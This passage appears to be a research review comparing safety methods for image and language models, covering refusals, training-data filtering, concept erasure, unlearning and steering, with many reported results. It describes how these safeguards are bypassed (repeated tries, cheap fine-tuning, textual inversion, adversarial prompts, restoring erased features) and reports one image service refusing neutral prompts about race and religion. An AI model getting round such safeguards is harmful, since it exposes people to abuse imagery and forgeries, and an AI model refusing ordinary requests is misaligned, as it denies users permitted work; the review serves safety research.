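The large differences between companies suggest that policy and effort matter a lot. An image service can decline to draw a hateful message, as GPT Image 2 did 94% of the time, but outsiders cannot see whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. On a second set of prompts, which also covered physical harm, fraud and pornography, GPT Image 2 returned pictures for 78% and the other three for at least 95%.

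GPT Image 2 also did much worse when Zhu and colleagues requested pictures that enable harm, such as forged records. It refused 5.38% of the 669 requests, the highest rate among 11 generators, which averaged 2.45%. Its pictures also carried out the harmful aim most fully, with 94.6% scoring above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Among the 11 generators, those that followed prompts more accurately also made pictures more useful for harm. Zhu and colleagues then asked five people to compare 100 of the pictures with text versions of the same content. The raters thought the pictures supported the harmful purpose better, especially when the aim was to fake a record or imitate an app's screen. A model that refuses to write such material but generates it as an image could therefore provide the version that is more useful for harm.

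Services can also refuse too much. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of prompts, while GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 returned none for 44% of prompts about race and 29.9% of prompts about religion. Some of these prompts were neutral, such as one about Persian people's social and cultural outlook.

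In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Nano Banana 2 refused only 2.99% of harmful requests. The prompts differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the model's safeguards respond more to sensitive subjects than to how a picture is likely to be used. A forged receipt can look like any other receipt, which makes it harder to spot than a mention of ethnicity. More refusal training of the same kind could cause more mistaken refusals without stopping many forgeries.

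### An experiment that would isolate transfer

None of these studies changes refusal training for one kind of output and measures the effect on the other. Giving one model the same requests for text and for images would remove the problem of different targets, but it would not show what caused any gap between the two, because outsiders rarely know which kinds of requests a company used in refusal training.

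To find the cause, researchers could make three copies of an open unified model that has had no refusal training. They would leave copy A unchanged, train copy B to refuse harmful requests for text, and train copy C to refuse harmful requests for pictures. Both training sets would cover the same topics, all of which would have to be suitable for both text and pictures. For example, a hateful slogan can be a sentence or a poster, and bad medical advice can be a paragraph or a leaflet.

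The researchers would then ask all three copies for both kinds of output with every outside filter turned off. The effect of text training on pictures would be

transfer = (picture refusals in B − picture refusals in A) / (text refusals in B − text refusals in A)

Suppose text training raises text refusals from 5% to 85% and picture refusals from 5% to 45%. The 40-point gain for pictures is half the 80-point gain for text, so transfer is 0.5. Copy C would give the same measure for transfer from images to text.

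People who don't know which copy produced each output would need to check the results and count damaged pictures separately from refusals. The test should also include harmless requests, such as pictures of bicycles. If copy B began to refuse these, the training would have made it refuse more pictures in general instead of teaching it which ones are harmful. Where even a test picture would be illegal or abusive, the researchers could use a harmless stand-in, as Aerni and colleagues did with feet.

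The experiment could also measure how much picture training a developer saves by training on text first. After the first round of tests, the researchers could train copy B on picture requests until it refused them as often as copy C. If copy C had needed 10,000 picture examples and copy B needed only 1,000, training on text would have saved 90% of the picture examples. If copy B also needed 10,000, a developer would have to do the full refusal training for pictures even after training on text.

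## Does filtering the training data work as well for images?

Refusal training taught the Janus-Pro model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, but the model could still draw them. Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from ever gaining a harmful ability. Developers remove the relevant pictures or documents and train the model from scratch on what remains.

The main obstacle to filtering for image models is that they can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of riders can draw an astronaut on horseback, even if no training picture showed one. In the same way, a model that has learned about children and about adult nudity may combine them even if its training data contained no sexual picture of a child. So removing CSAM from the training data, though necessary, may not be enough.

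Even known abuse images are hard to remove completely. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, whose makers had searched it for CSAM, still included links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline, but early versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, had already been trained on it.

Image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so the child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping all pictures of children out of training data that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations. In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues became the first to test whether excluding pictures of children works.

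### Finding every child in a collection

A developer could instead remove sexual pictures and keep pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove pictures of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had removed pictures that a program scored as highly sexual, but the model still produced explicit images in later tests. In an earlier experiment, the developers of a model called GLIDE removed all pictures of people. They could not get the resulting model to draw a person, but few customers would want such a generator.

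The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in pictures. Some searched captions for words such as "toddler", some estimated age from faces, and others asked an AI model whether a picture showed a child. The researchers tested them on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images. The best method combined an AI model with a long list of words. It found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without one. About two-thirds of the pictures it flagged contained no child.

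A miss rate of 6% would leave millions of pictures of children in a collection of billions. The most accurate detection method would have taken about 32 years to check LAION-Face, a collection of 34 million pictures containing faces, one picture at a time. So the researchers used a faster method that found 87.3% of the children, which left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the filtered collection. About 9,800 remained in the much smaller CC3M.

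### Generating a child after filtering

Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections, keeping everything else the same. They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content. The filter had removed most images of children but left many of adults in glasses, so the filtered models had to combine the concepts of a child and glasses. Human raters judged the results.

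The researchers measured how many tries a user needs. If each try succeeds with probability r, the number needed for an overall chance α of at least one success is the smallest whole number n for which

n ≥ log(1 − α) / log(1 − r)

Suppose a filter cuts r, the chance that a single try succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.2. The user then needs 11 tries instead of 4 for a 90% chance of success, which adds perhaps a minute. To raise the number of tries to 10,000, the filter would have to cut r to about one in 4,300. At five seconds a picture, a determined user could still finish in about 14 hours.

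In the experiment, a user of the filtered CC3M model needed 12 tries for a 95% chance of generating an image of a child wearing glasses, which implies that between 22% and 24% of single tries succeeded. A user of the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9 tries. When the researchers used software to improve the prompts automatically, the numbers fell to 9 for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face.

Filtering had a larger effect on age. The children in the unfiltered models' images looked between seven and eight years old on average, while those in the filtered models' images looked about 15. This may make a model less useful to some abusers, but a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

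Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. The researchers trained each filtered model further on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The CC3M model then took only one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model took no more. The average apparent age fell to 11.3 and 9.9, respectively.

The researchers also personalised the models to draw particular children, using photographs of three child actors who became famous after the training images were collected. Filtering made no significant difference to whether raters saw a child wearing glasses or recognised the actor. For a particular child whose photographs are online, this result matters more than the number of tries, because an abuser can use those photographs to give the model what filtering removed.

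Better detection would not solve the fine-tuning problem. To simulate a perfect filter, the researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training had ended. None of their prompts produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 attempts showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

The filter also damaged harmless abilities. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing a playground, probably because most playground pictures with faces in them show children. Both filtered models made mothers look older, and the LAION-Face model more often drew women in the style of a painting. A filter that discarded fewer harmless pictures fixed some of these problems in the LAION-Face model but made the CC3M model worse at drawing playgrounds.

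Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights closed and none when it publishes them. The open-weights conclusion is well supported for the stand-in, since fine-tuning worked even against a perfect filter. It is less certain how well it carries over to CSAM, because glasses change a face much less than sexual content changes a whole picture, and the tests did not cover bodies or poses. On the other hand, commercial models learn from far more pictures and combine concepts better than the small models in the study.

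### How the share of unsafe pictures affects a model

The study of child filtering compared a filtered collection with an unfiltered one. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on several collections, increasing the share of unsafe pictures in steps. They then generated 10,000 images with each version, using 9,000 prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless ones. A classifier called LlavaGuard judged which pictures were unsafe, a broad label that covered violence, nudity, hate, weapons, self-harm and disasters.

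| Training pictures | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Generated images judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 412,000, with repeats | 25.5% |
| About 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with repeats | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

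Models produced more unsafe images as the unsafe share of their training data rose, though the increase was small above 5%. This share mattered more than the number of unsafe pictures. Two of the collections contained the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, but 20.6% of the generated images were unsafe when those pictures were mixed with 8 million others, compared with 26.2% when they were part of a collection of only 1 million.

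This makes sense because every model went through 100,000 training steps with 256 pictures in each, or 25.6 million viewings in total. When 1.2% of the collection was unsafe, about 310,000 of those viewings were of unsafe pictures, however large the collection was. To check whether the share or the number of viewings mattered, the researchers trained another model on a collection with 0.6% unsafe pictures and then kept training it for twice as long. The unsafe rate barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

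Harmless prompts led to unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data. On the provocative prompts, removing the unsafe 1.2% of training pictures cut the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%. If every prompt had this average chance of success, a user would need 15 tries instead of 12 for a 95% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. Real prompts vary, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that filtering alone would hardly slow down someone who keeps trying. Filtering did not lower standard measures of picture quality.

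The most important result for composition is the 16.6% unsafe-output rate that remained when the training data had no pictures labelled unsafe. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed some, Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged and retrained the model. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on real web photographs with no flagged pictures gave a higher rate, 23.1%, so the problem did not come from the computer-generated pictures that made up the main collections.

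The text encoder accounts for some of the rest, because it was trained on other data that the filter did not cover. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to suppress unsafe meanings, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. The researchers attribute much of what remains to the model's ability to compose unsafe scenes from safe parts, though they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. The size of the remainder also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. The four classifiers' rates for the cleanest model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

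### Filtering text about biology and medicine

Filtering has looked more durable in text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of blocked words, about 8% of the total. A milder filter sent some of these documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

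The researchers tested the models on questions about related but less dangerous biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer by guessing from the options, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

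O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge. But Friedrich and colleagues found that, in image models, fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the cleanest model's unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things.

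The filtered language models had a weakness similar to the problem with uploaded photographs. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models used it almost as an unfiltered model would, because the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them.

Later studies confirm that filtering text reduces a model's knowledge of the targeted subject, but they disagree about how long the effect lasts. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, while the model kept its useful abilities.

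Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. When they hid individual medical words and phrases during training, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models. The image results show no such trend so far. When Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their model, the benefit of filtering stayed about the same.

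Medical knowledge also came back much faster than the results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical research, roughly the length of a novel, the model matched an unfiltered one. One likely reason for the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of medical papers, which can improve just from learning their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer questions about biology, which requires knowing the facts.

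Glarou and Jaggi also used some of the discarded documents as negative examples, adjusting the model once every 50 training steps to make those documents less likely. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone.

Companies publish little evidence on how well filtering works in large models. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for its open-weight language model (Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

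### The kind of output or the kind of ability

The text and image studies removed different kinds of ability, so their results don't show that filtering works for text and fails for images. Drawing a child wearing glasses combines two things that appear in millions of pictures, while answering a question about how a virus spreads depends on particular facts that appear in few documents. If this difference explains the results, filtering should work for some images and fail for some text.

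Filtering works for some images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not draw Sprigatito until someone gave it pictures of the character, just as a language model cannot recite a fact it was never given. In *No Safe Dose*, the amount of unsafe training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, where the model has to learn what something looks like. It had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, which often depend on how ordinary people and objects appear together.

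Filtering is also less effective for some kinds of text. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed hacking material from the training of its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Much of hacking is reading code and finding mistakes in it, which a model also learns from ordinary programming. Other researchers have filtered toxic language from training text and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

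Filtering has also been tested outside text and images, on models that learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, predictions worsened mostly for those families, so the models could not easily fill the gap from related material. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the largest model's performance for less than $80.

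The protein study separates the question of whether a user can get around a filter by prompting from the question of how cheaply someone with the weights can restore what the filter removed. Whether prompting works seems to depend more on the kind of ability than on the kind of output. Text may have no great advantage on the second question. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who had the right documents.

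Obtaining those documents may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a dataset from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. Ordinary pictures of children, however, are easy to find. For both text and images, a filter stays effective longer when the material it removes is scarce.

Retrying also helps more when the user can recognize a correct result. Someone who generates 12 pictures can see at once which of them shows a child wearing glasses, so a 22% success rate gives them what they want within minutes. At the same success rate, someone who asks 12 times for an unfamiliar laboratory procedure and gets 12 different answers will have mostly wrong instructions, and cannot tell which answer is right without already knowing the procedure.

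### A matched experiment

To tell whether the effect of filtering depends on the kind of output or the kind of ability, researchers would need to filter both kinds of ability from one model and test it in both text and images. They could do this by training a unified model from scratch, and filtering harmless topics would be enough for the test.

To test specialised knowledge, the researchers could invent a machine with 30 parts and include training documents that explain how to assemble it and pictures that show the assembled parts. To test a combination of common concepts, they could use penguins playing the piano, which a model can describe in a story or draw. They would train one copy of the model on all the data, a second on data without the machine, and a third on data that includes penguins and pianos but never together.

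Real filters miss things, so the researchers should repeat the training with 6% of the unwanted material left in. Comparing these copies with the perfectly filtered ones would show how much of the remaining ability comes from missed examples and how much from composition. Reviewers would check each story, drawing and set of instructions without knowing which copy produced it. The researchers would then calculate how many tries are needed for a 95% chance of success.

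Suppose filtering raised the number of tries needed from 2 to 3 for the penguins and from 2 to 500 for the machine, in both text and pictures. The kind of ability would then explain why the existing studies differ. If the machine instead needed 500 tries in text but only 5 in pictures, the kind of output would matter too.

The next step would be to fine-tune every copy on the missing material and record how many examples and how much computing each ability took to restore. One picture can show all 30 parts while a paragraph may describe only three, so the researchers could match examples by the number of parts each one reveals rather than only counting them. They should also fine-tune the copies on unrelated material, since this made image models less safe in *No Safe Dose* but had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*. Finally, they should put a diagram or a page of instructions in the prompt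 to see how much of the lost ability a user can supply.

All of this would require models of at least two sizes. For medical text and viral proteins, filtering became more effective as models got larger, so a test on small models alone could miss an advantage for text over images that emerges only in larger models.

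## Can harmful content be suppressed inside an image model?

Filtering the training data means training a model from scratch, and a developer may notice a problem only after the model is in use. Two other methods take less computation and work on a finished model. Concept erasure edits the weights so that a prompt no longer produces a given subject, such as nudity or a cartoon character. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the values the model computes each time someone uses it. Both methods have close equivalents for language models, so they test the shared-problem view fairly directly.

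### Editing a concept out of the weights

A diffusion model can estimate the noise in a picture with the prompt or without it, and the difference between the two estimates is the prompt's pull on the picture. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method from 2023, reverses that pull. It fine-tunes the model towards

new estimate (concept) = old estimate (no prompt) − s × [old estimate (concept) − old estimate (no prompt)]

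where s sets the strength. A prompt for the erased concept then pushes the picture away from it.

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes two other early methods. Concept Ablation trains the model to treat the unwanted concept as a more general one, so a request for a particular cartoon cat might produce an ordinary cat. Forget-Me-Not weakens the links between the concept's name and regions of the picture. In 2024, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaced such training with a single calculation that rewrites the cross-attention layers, through which the denoising network takes in the encoded prompt. A developer could give "weapon" the effect of "tool" while leaving the effects of other words roughly unchanged.

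Researchers developed these methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports that existing methods fail on Flux, a newer generator with a different training method and an extra text encoder. A safeguard can therefore fail to transfer even between image models.

Erasure can suppress images of famous people as well as objects. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts about political figures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, making two pictures for each. For 91.4% of the prompts, at least one picture showed the risky content. UCE cut this to 23.9%, and the newer method SPEED cut it to 20.1%. But these methods work on names the model knows, so they would do little for someone it doesn't know, such as Jane Doe.

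### Whether the concept has gone

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using everyday categories such as airplanes. The unmodified model drew the requested object in 96.1% of pictures. ESD reduced this to 26.5%, UCE to 18.5%, and Receler, which also trains the model against adversarial prompts, to 15.0%. When the researchers wrote prompts designed to defeat erasure, the rate rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE but stayed at 14.8% for Receler.

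The researchers then used a common image-editing technique, which runs the denoising process backwards to find the starting noise that would reproduce a given photograph. When they did this with pictures of an erased object and left the prompt empty, models without adversarial training generated the object more than 90% of the time.

This result applies only partly to uploaded photographs. The starting noise came from a picture that already showed the object, while someone who wants to undress a stranger starts from a photograph that shows her face but no nudity. The result suggests that erasing a person from a model would not stop people from editing her photograph. It provides little evidence about whether a model without the concept of nudity could add it to the photograph.

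Even when the input is text, a model may rarely draw an erased concept from ordinary prompts for either of two reasons. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, in which the model is steered away from a concept it can still draw, from removal, in which it can no longer draw the concept well. To tell them apart, they used textual inversion, which searches for an artificial "word" (a list of numbers that matches no real word) that makes the model draw the concept again. They tested ten objects and three artistic styles.

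| Method | Concept appears with ordinary prompts | Concept appears with an artificial word | Model still draws unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

UCE appears to remove a concept almost perfectly when tested with ordinary prompts, but someone who searches for the right input can still make the model produce it. STEREO, which finds inputs that bring the concept back and then trains against them, and gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the concept, resist such searches much better. Both also make the model worse at drawing unrelated things. STEREO still failed to suppress the concept 21.2% of the time when the unmodified model did the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the STEREO model finished the picture.

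In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate features, to find features in the denoising network that responded less to a concept after erasure. During generation, they added back the original model's values for about 30 of these features, using the same values for every prompt. The concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, including 26 of the 28 that involved objects or nudity. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not return.

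Those figures probably overstate how easily a concept returns. They are based on the better result from two ways of choosing where to intervene, and the detector sometimes counted cat fur as a cat. In a fresh test on cats and UCE, with the method fixed beforehand, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none after the researchers added random features. The added values also carry information from the original model, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether the erased model is responding to that information or to something it still stores.

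New methods still score well on ordinary prompts. According to *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), a method called CeFlune raised the average erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14.17% to 96.83%, and pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. Another method, SAeUron, reached 100%, but its score for matching prompts fell from about 26 to 14. Given the results of Lu and colleagues, a rate near 100% on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a concept is gone until someone has also tried to bring it back.

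### Unlearning in language models

The equivalent of erasure in language models is called unlearning. If a model has memorised someone's private details, its developer can retrain it without them, but that is too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning tries to approximate the result by adjusting the finished model. One common approach minimises

loss = −(error on text to forget) + λ × (error on text to keep)

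The first term makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text through gradient ascent, which Lu and colleagues also applied to images. The second term preserves the model's performance on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Unlearning has the same problem as erasure. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that two researchers tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books in 2023, but later analysis found traces of the books. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) explains that fine-tuning may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact, so a rephrased question can still elicit it. This is close to what Lu and colleagues call avoidance.

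Removing information from a model's weights also doesn't prevent a system from getting it elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that combine a model with stored memories, searchable documents and tools. It concludes that testing the model alone cannot show that information is gone from the whole system or will stay gone after later updates.

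Language researchers have a better way to check whether unlearning worked. The TOFU benchmark trains a model on facts about invented authors, applies unlearning, and compares the result with a model that never saw those facts. None of the image studies above makes that comparison, so they can show that a concept came back but not how close the erased model is to one that never learned it.

The same weakness appears in both fields, and gradient ascent works in both with similar drawbacks. This modestly supports the shared-problem view, but neither field has a reliable solution that the other could adopt.

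### Steering a model while it runs

Steering relies on a regularity in how models represent prompts. Suppose h(prompt) is the list of numbers a model computes for a prompt. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one harmful detail and average the differences:

v = average of [h(safe prompt) − h(unsafe prompt)]

The result is a vector that points from harmful towards safe. During generation, a program replaces h with

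h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In a toy model with only two numbers, a safe prompt at (1, 4) and an unsafe one at (3, 1) give v = (−2, 3), and a strength of 2 adds (−4, 6) to every prompt. Nothing in the formula checks whether a prompt is harmful, so harmless prompts shift by the same amount.

Poppi and colleagues tested whether a vector from a language model would work in an image generator. They averaged 1,000 pairs of prompts, covering six kinds of harm, in each of three language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3.5). An image generator's text encoder represents the same sentence with different numbers, so they had to translate the vector. They ran 27,000 harmless texts, from encyclopedia articles and photo captions, through both models and used most of them to fit a mapping from one set of numbers to the other. For the mapping, they tried a rotation, a linear regression and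 a small neural network. They then rescaled the translated vector to match the typical size of the generator's numbers. None of these steps required harmful examples from the image generator.

They applied the vectors to four generators and tested each with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A picture counted as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. The table gives the attack success rate as a proportion, with an image-distance score in brackets. This score compares pictures made from harmless captions with real ones and rises as quality falls.

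| Generator | Unmodified | Random vector | Vector learned in the generator | Vector from Llama 3.1, by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.307 (29.2) | 0.281 (31.8) | 0.085 (35.3) | 0.038 (34.4) |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.286 (34.5) | 0.299 (36.6) | 0.096 (43.5) | 0.035 (49.1) |
| Qwen-Image | 0.384 (31.5) | 0.222 (42.1) | 0.163 (34.6) | 0.087 (43.1) |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.304 (31.7) | 0.171 (45.8) | 0.091 (42.1) | 0.002 (73.5) |

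The most impressive result was on Flux1-Schnell, where the vector from Llama cut unsafe pictures by nearly 90%. It beat a vector learned from harmful prompts in the generator itself and did slightly less damage to harmless pictures. However, this advantage depended on the mapping and the prompts. With the other two mappings, the rate of unsafe pictures was 0.110 and 0.114, worse than with the generator's own vector. The generator's own vector also did better on a second set of 1,000 prompts, with a rate of 0.040 against 0.076 for the rotated Llama vector.

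Using a larger language model did not produce a better vector. Vectors from larger versions of Llama and Mistral preserved picture quality better but left more unsafe pictures, and a larger Qwen made almost no difference. Transferred vectors also reduced unsafe output from a video generator, Wan2.2. The researchers report a fall from about 0.75 to 0.07, but the 0.75 was measured at a strength of −3, which pushes the model towards harmful content, so the improvement over the unmodified generator is smaller.

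### What the steering experiment transferred

Some of the reduction in attack success comes from damage to the images. Random vectors, which carry no information about harm, cut the attack success rate from 0.384 to 0.222 on Qwen-Image and from 0.304 to 0.171 on Z-Image-Turbo, but they also made harmless pictures worse. A garbled picture rarely triggers a nudity detector, as Leng and colleagues found with diffusion models that could not follow their prompts. The near-zero attack success rate of 0.002 on Z-Image-Turbo came with an image-distance score of 73.5, more than double the original 31.7, so it is poor evidence of a usable safeguard.

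The regression mapping provides a fairer comparison. With Llama as the source, it reached 0.171 on Qwen-Image with an image-distance score of 33.9, compared with 0.222 and 42.1 for the random vector. On Z-Image-Turbo it reached 0.105 with an image-distance score of 42.2. On both models it was safer and less damaging to the images than the random vector. The vector's direction therefore matters, and some information about harm carried over from the language model.

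The vector carried over to another model that reads text. Poppi and colleagues added it to the output of the text encoder, which in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo is itself a Qwen model that handles language. They did not change the denoising network, which makes the picture. The experiment shows that different systems represent the harmfulness of a written request in similar ways, but it does not show that the denoising network shares anything with a language model. A developer who only wants fewer violent pictures may not care about this distinction, but it matters to the claim that text and image safety are one problem.

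The experiment also does little to help the person depicted. In an extra demonstration, the researchers built vectors to remove eight public figures from images. To build them, they replaced the people in ordinary captions with public figures, changing "a person walking in the rain" to "Taylor Swift walking in the rain". They show example pictures in which the public figure no longer appears, but report no success rates. The method works only with names that the models recognise, and it still cannot take account of consent.

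### Offensive words inside pictures

An image generator that can draw legible signs can also draw slurs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested safeguards from both image-model and language-model safety on this problem. A slur on a sign is both text and image, so this ought to be a favourable case for transferring safeguards between the two fields.

One of the safeguards, AURA, comes from language-model research and dampens the neurons most associated with toxic text. The researchers applied it to an image generator's text encoder and counted how many letters must change to turn the drawn word into the requested one. AURA raised the average by 2.56 letters for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones, so it mainly made the generator worse at spelling. ESD did a little better, with increases of 3.30 and 2.10, but they had to test it on Stable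 Diffusion 1.4, which could barely spell even without ESD. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder to move harmful prompts towards safe ones, also worsened the spelling of both kinds of word.

AURA's failure is evidence against expecting language-model safeguards to work unchanged on image models. But the image-model safeguards failed too, so the failures may have more to do with using broad methods on a narrow problem than with moving from text to images.

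Kumar and colleagues' own solution is narrower. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures that differed in one word, such as a panda holding a sign with a slur and the same panda with a harmless word on its sign. They fine-tuned the generator to produce the harmless picture for the offensive prompt, changing only the few layers that draw text. On Stable Diffusion 3, this raised the letter count for offensive words by 3.63, compared with 0.49 when they changed all the layers of the same type.

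In a user study, people recognised offensive words in 78.7% of pictures before the fine-tuning and 26.6% after it. They also recognised misspelled offensive words far less often, though the training had not included any. But recognition of harmless words fell by about a third, from 83.4% to 55.4%. That loss would make a generator hard to sell, so the method is promising but not yet a finished safeguard.

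### Harmless pictures near harmful ones

The loss of harmless words is part of a wider problem. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) examined methods that remove the same "unsafe" directions from every prompt. They collected 30 harmful phrases in each of seven categories, including violence, self-harm and hate, and measured how a text encoder represents the phrases.

The categories had little in common. Directions estimated from six of them described the seventh much less well than they described those six. Describing a single category took about 22 directions and describing all seven took about 187, so a safeguard that covers all seven has to remove many directions.

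Much of what suppression removes is harmless. A simple classifier trained to separate harmful phrases from ordinary ones caught 94.5% of unseen harmful phrases. It wrongly flagged only 3.4% of ordinary phrases, but 27% of harmless phrases on neighbouring subjects such as combat sports, historical conflicts and medical emergencies. Removing the shared directions also distorted these neighbouring phrases more than ordinary ones. The analysis covers only the text encoder, so it does not measure how many harmless images, such as pictures of boxing matches, a safeguard would spoil.

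These findings are compatible with the success of a single steering vector, which can lower the average rate if it covers the nudity and gore that the classifiers detect best, even if it misses other harms. Poppi and colleagues themselves got a better balance between safety and quality with a separate vector for each category, but they used the benchmark's own labels to decide which vectors each prompt needed. A real service would have to decide without those labels.

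Park and colleagues' method, CALM, tries to suppress harmful content inside the model. It stores pairs of harmful and harmless phrases and checks whether a prompt is closer to the harmful phrase in each pair. If the prompt matches no harmful category, CALM leaves it alone. Otherwise, it selects up to three categories and moves only the offending words, just far enough to put them on the harmless side. It makes a similar correction during the early denoising steps.

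On one set of adversarial prompts, CALM cut the attack success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 96.2% to 18.2%, while ESD cut it to 62.7% and UCE to 41.4%. Images generated from everyday captions matched their prompts almost as well as before. On another set of adversarial prompts, CALM cut the attack success rate of the newer FLUX.1 only from 73.4% to 43.0%. Park and colleagues regard CALM as one layer of protection and expect that attackers who know its stored phrases could bypass it more easily.

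A text-based correction can also miss harm that appears only in the picture. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the emerging picture instead. At each step, their method predicts the finished image, scores its safety with a classifier, and adjusts the encoded prompt c:

c′ = c + ρ × (the change in c that raises the safety score fastest)

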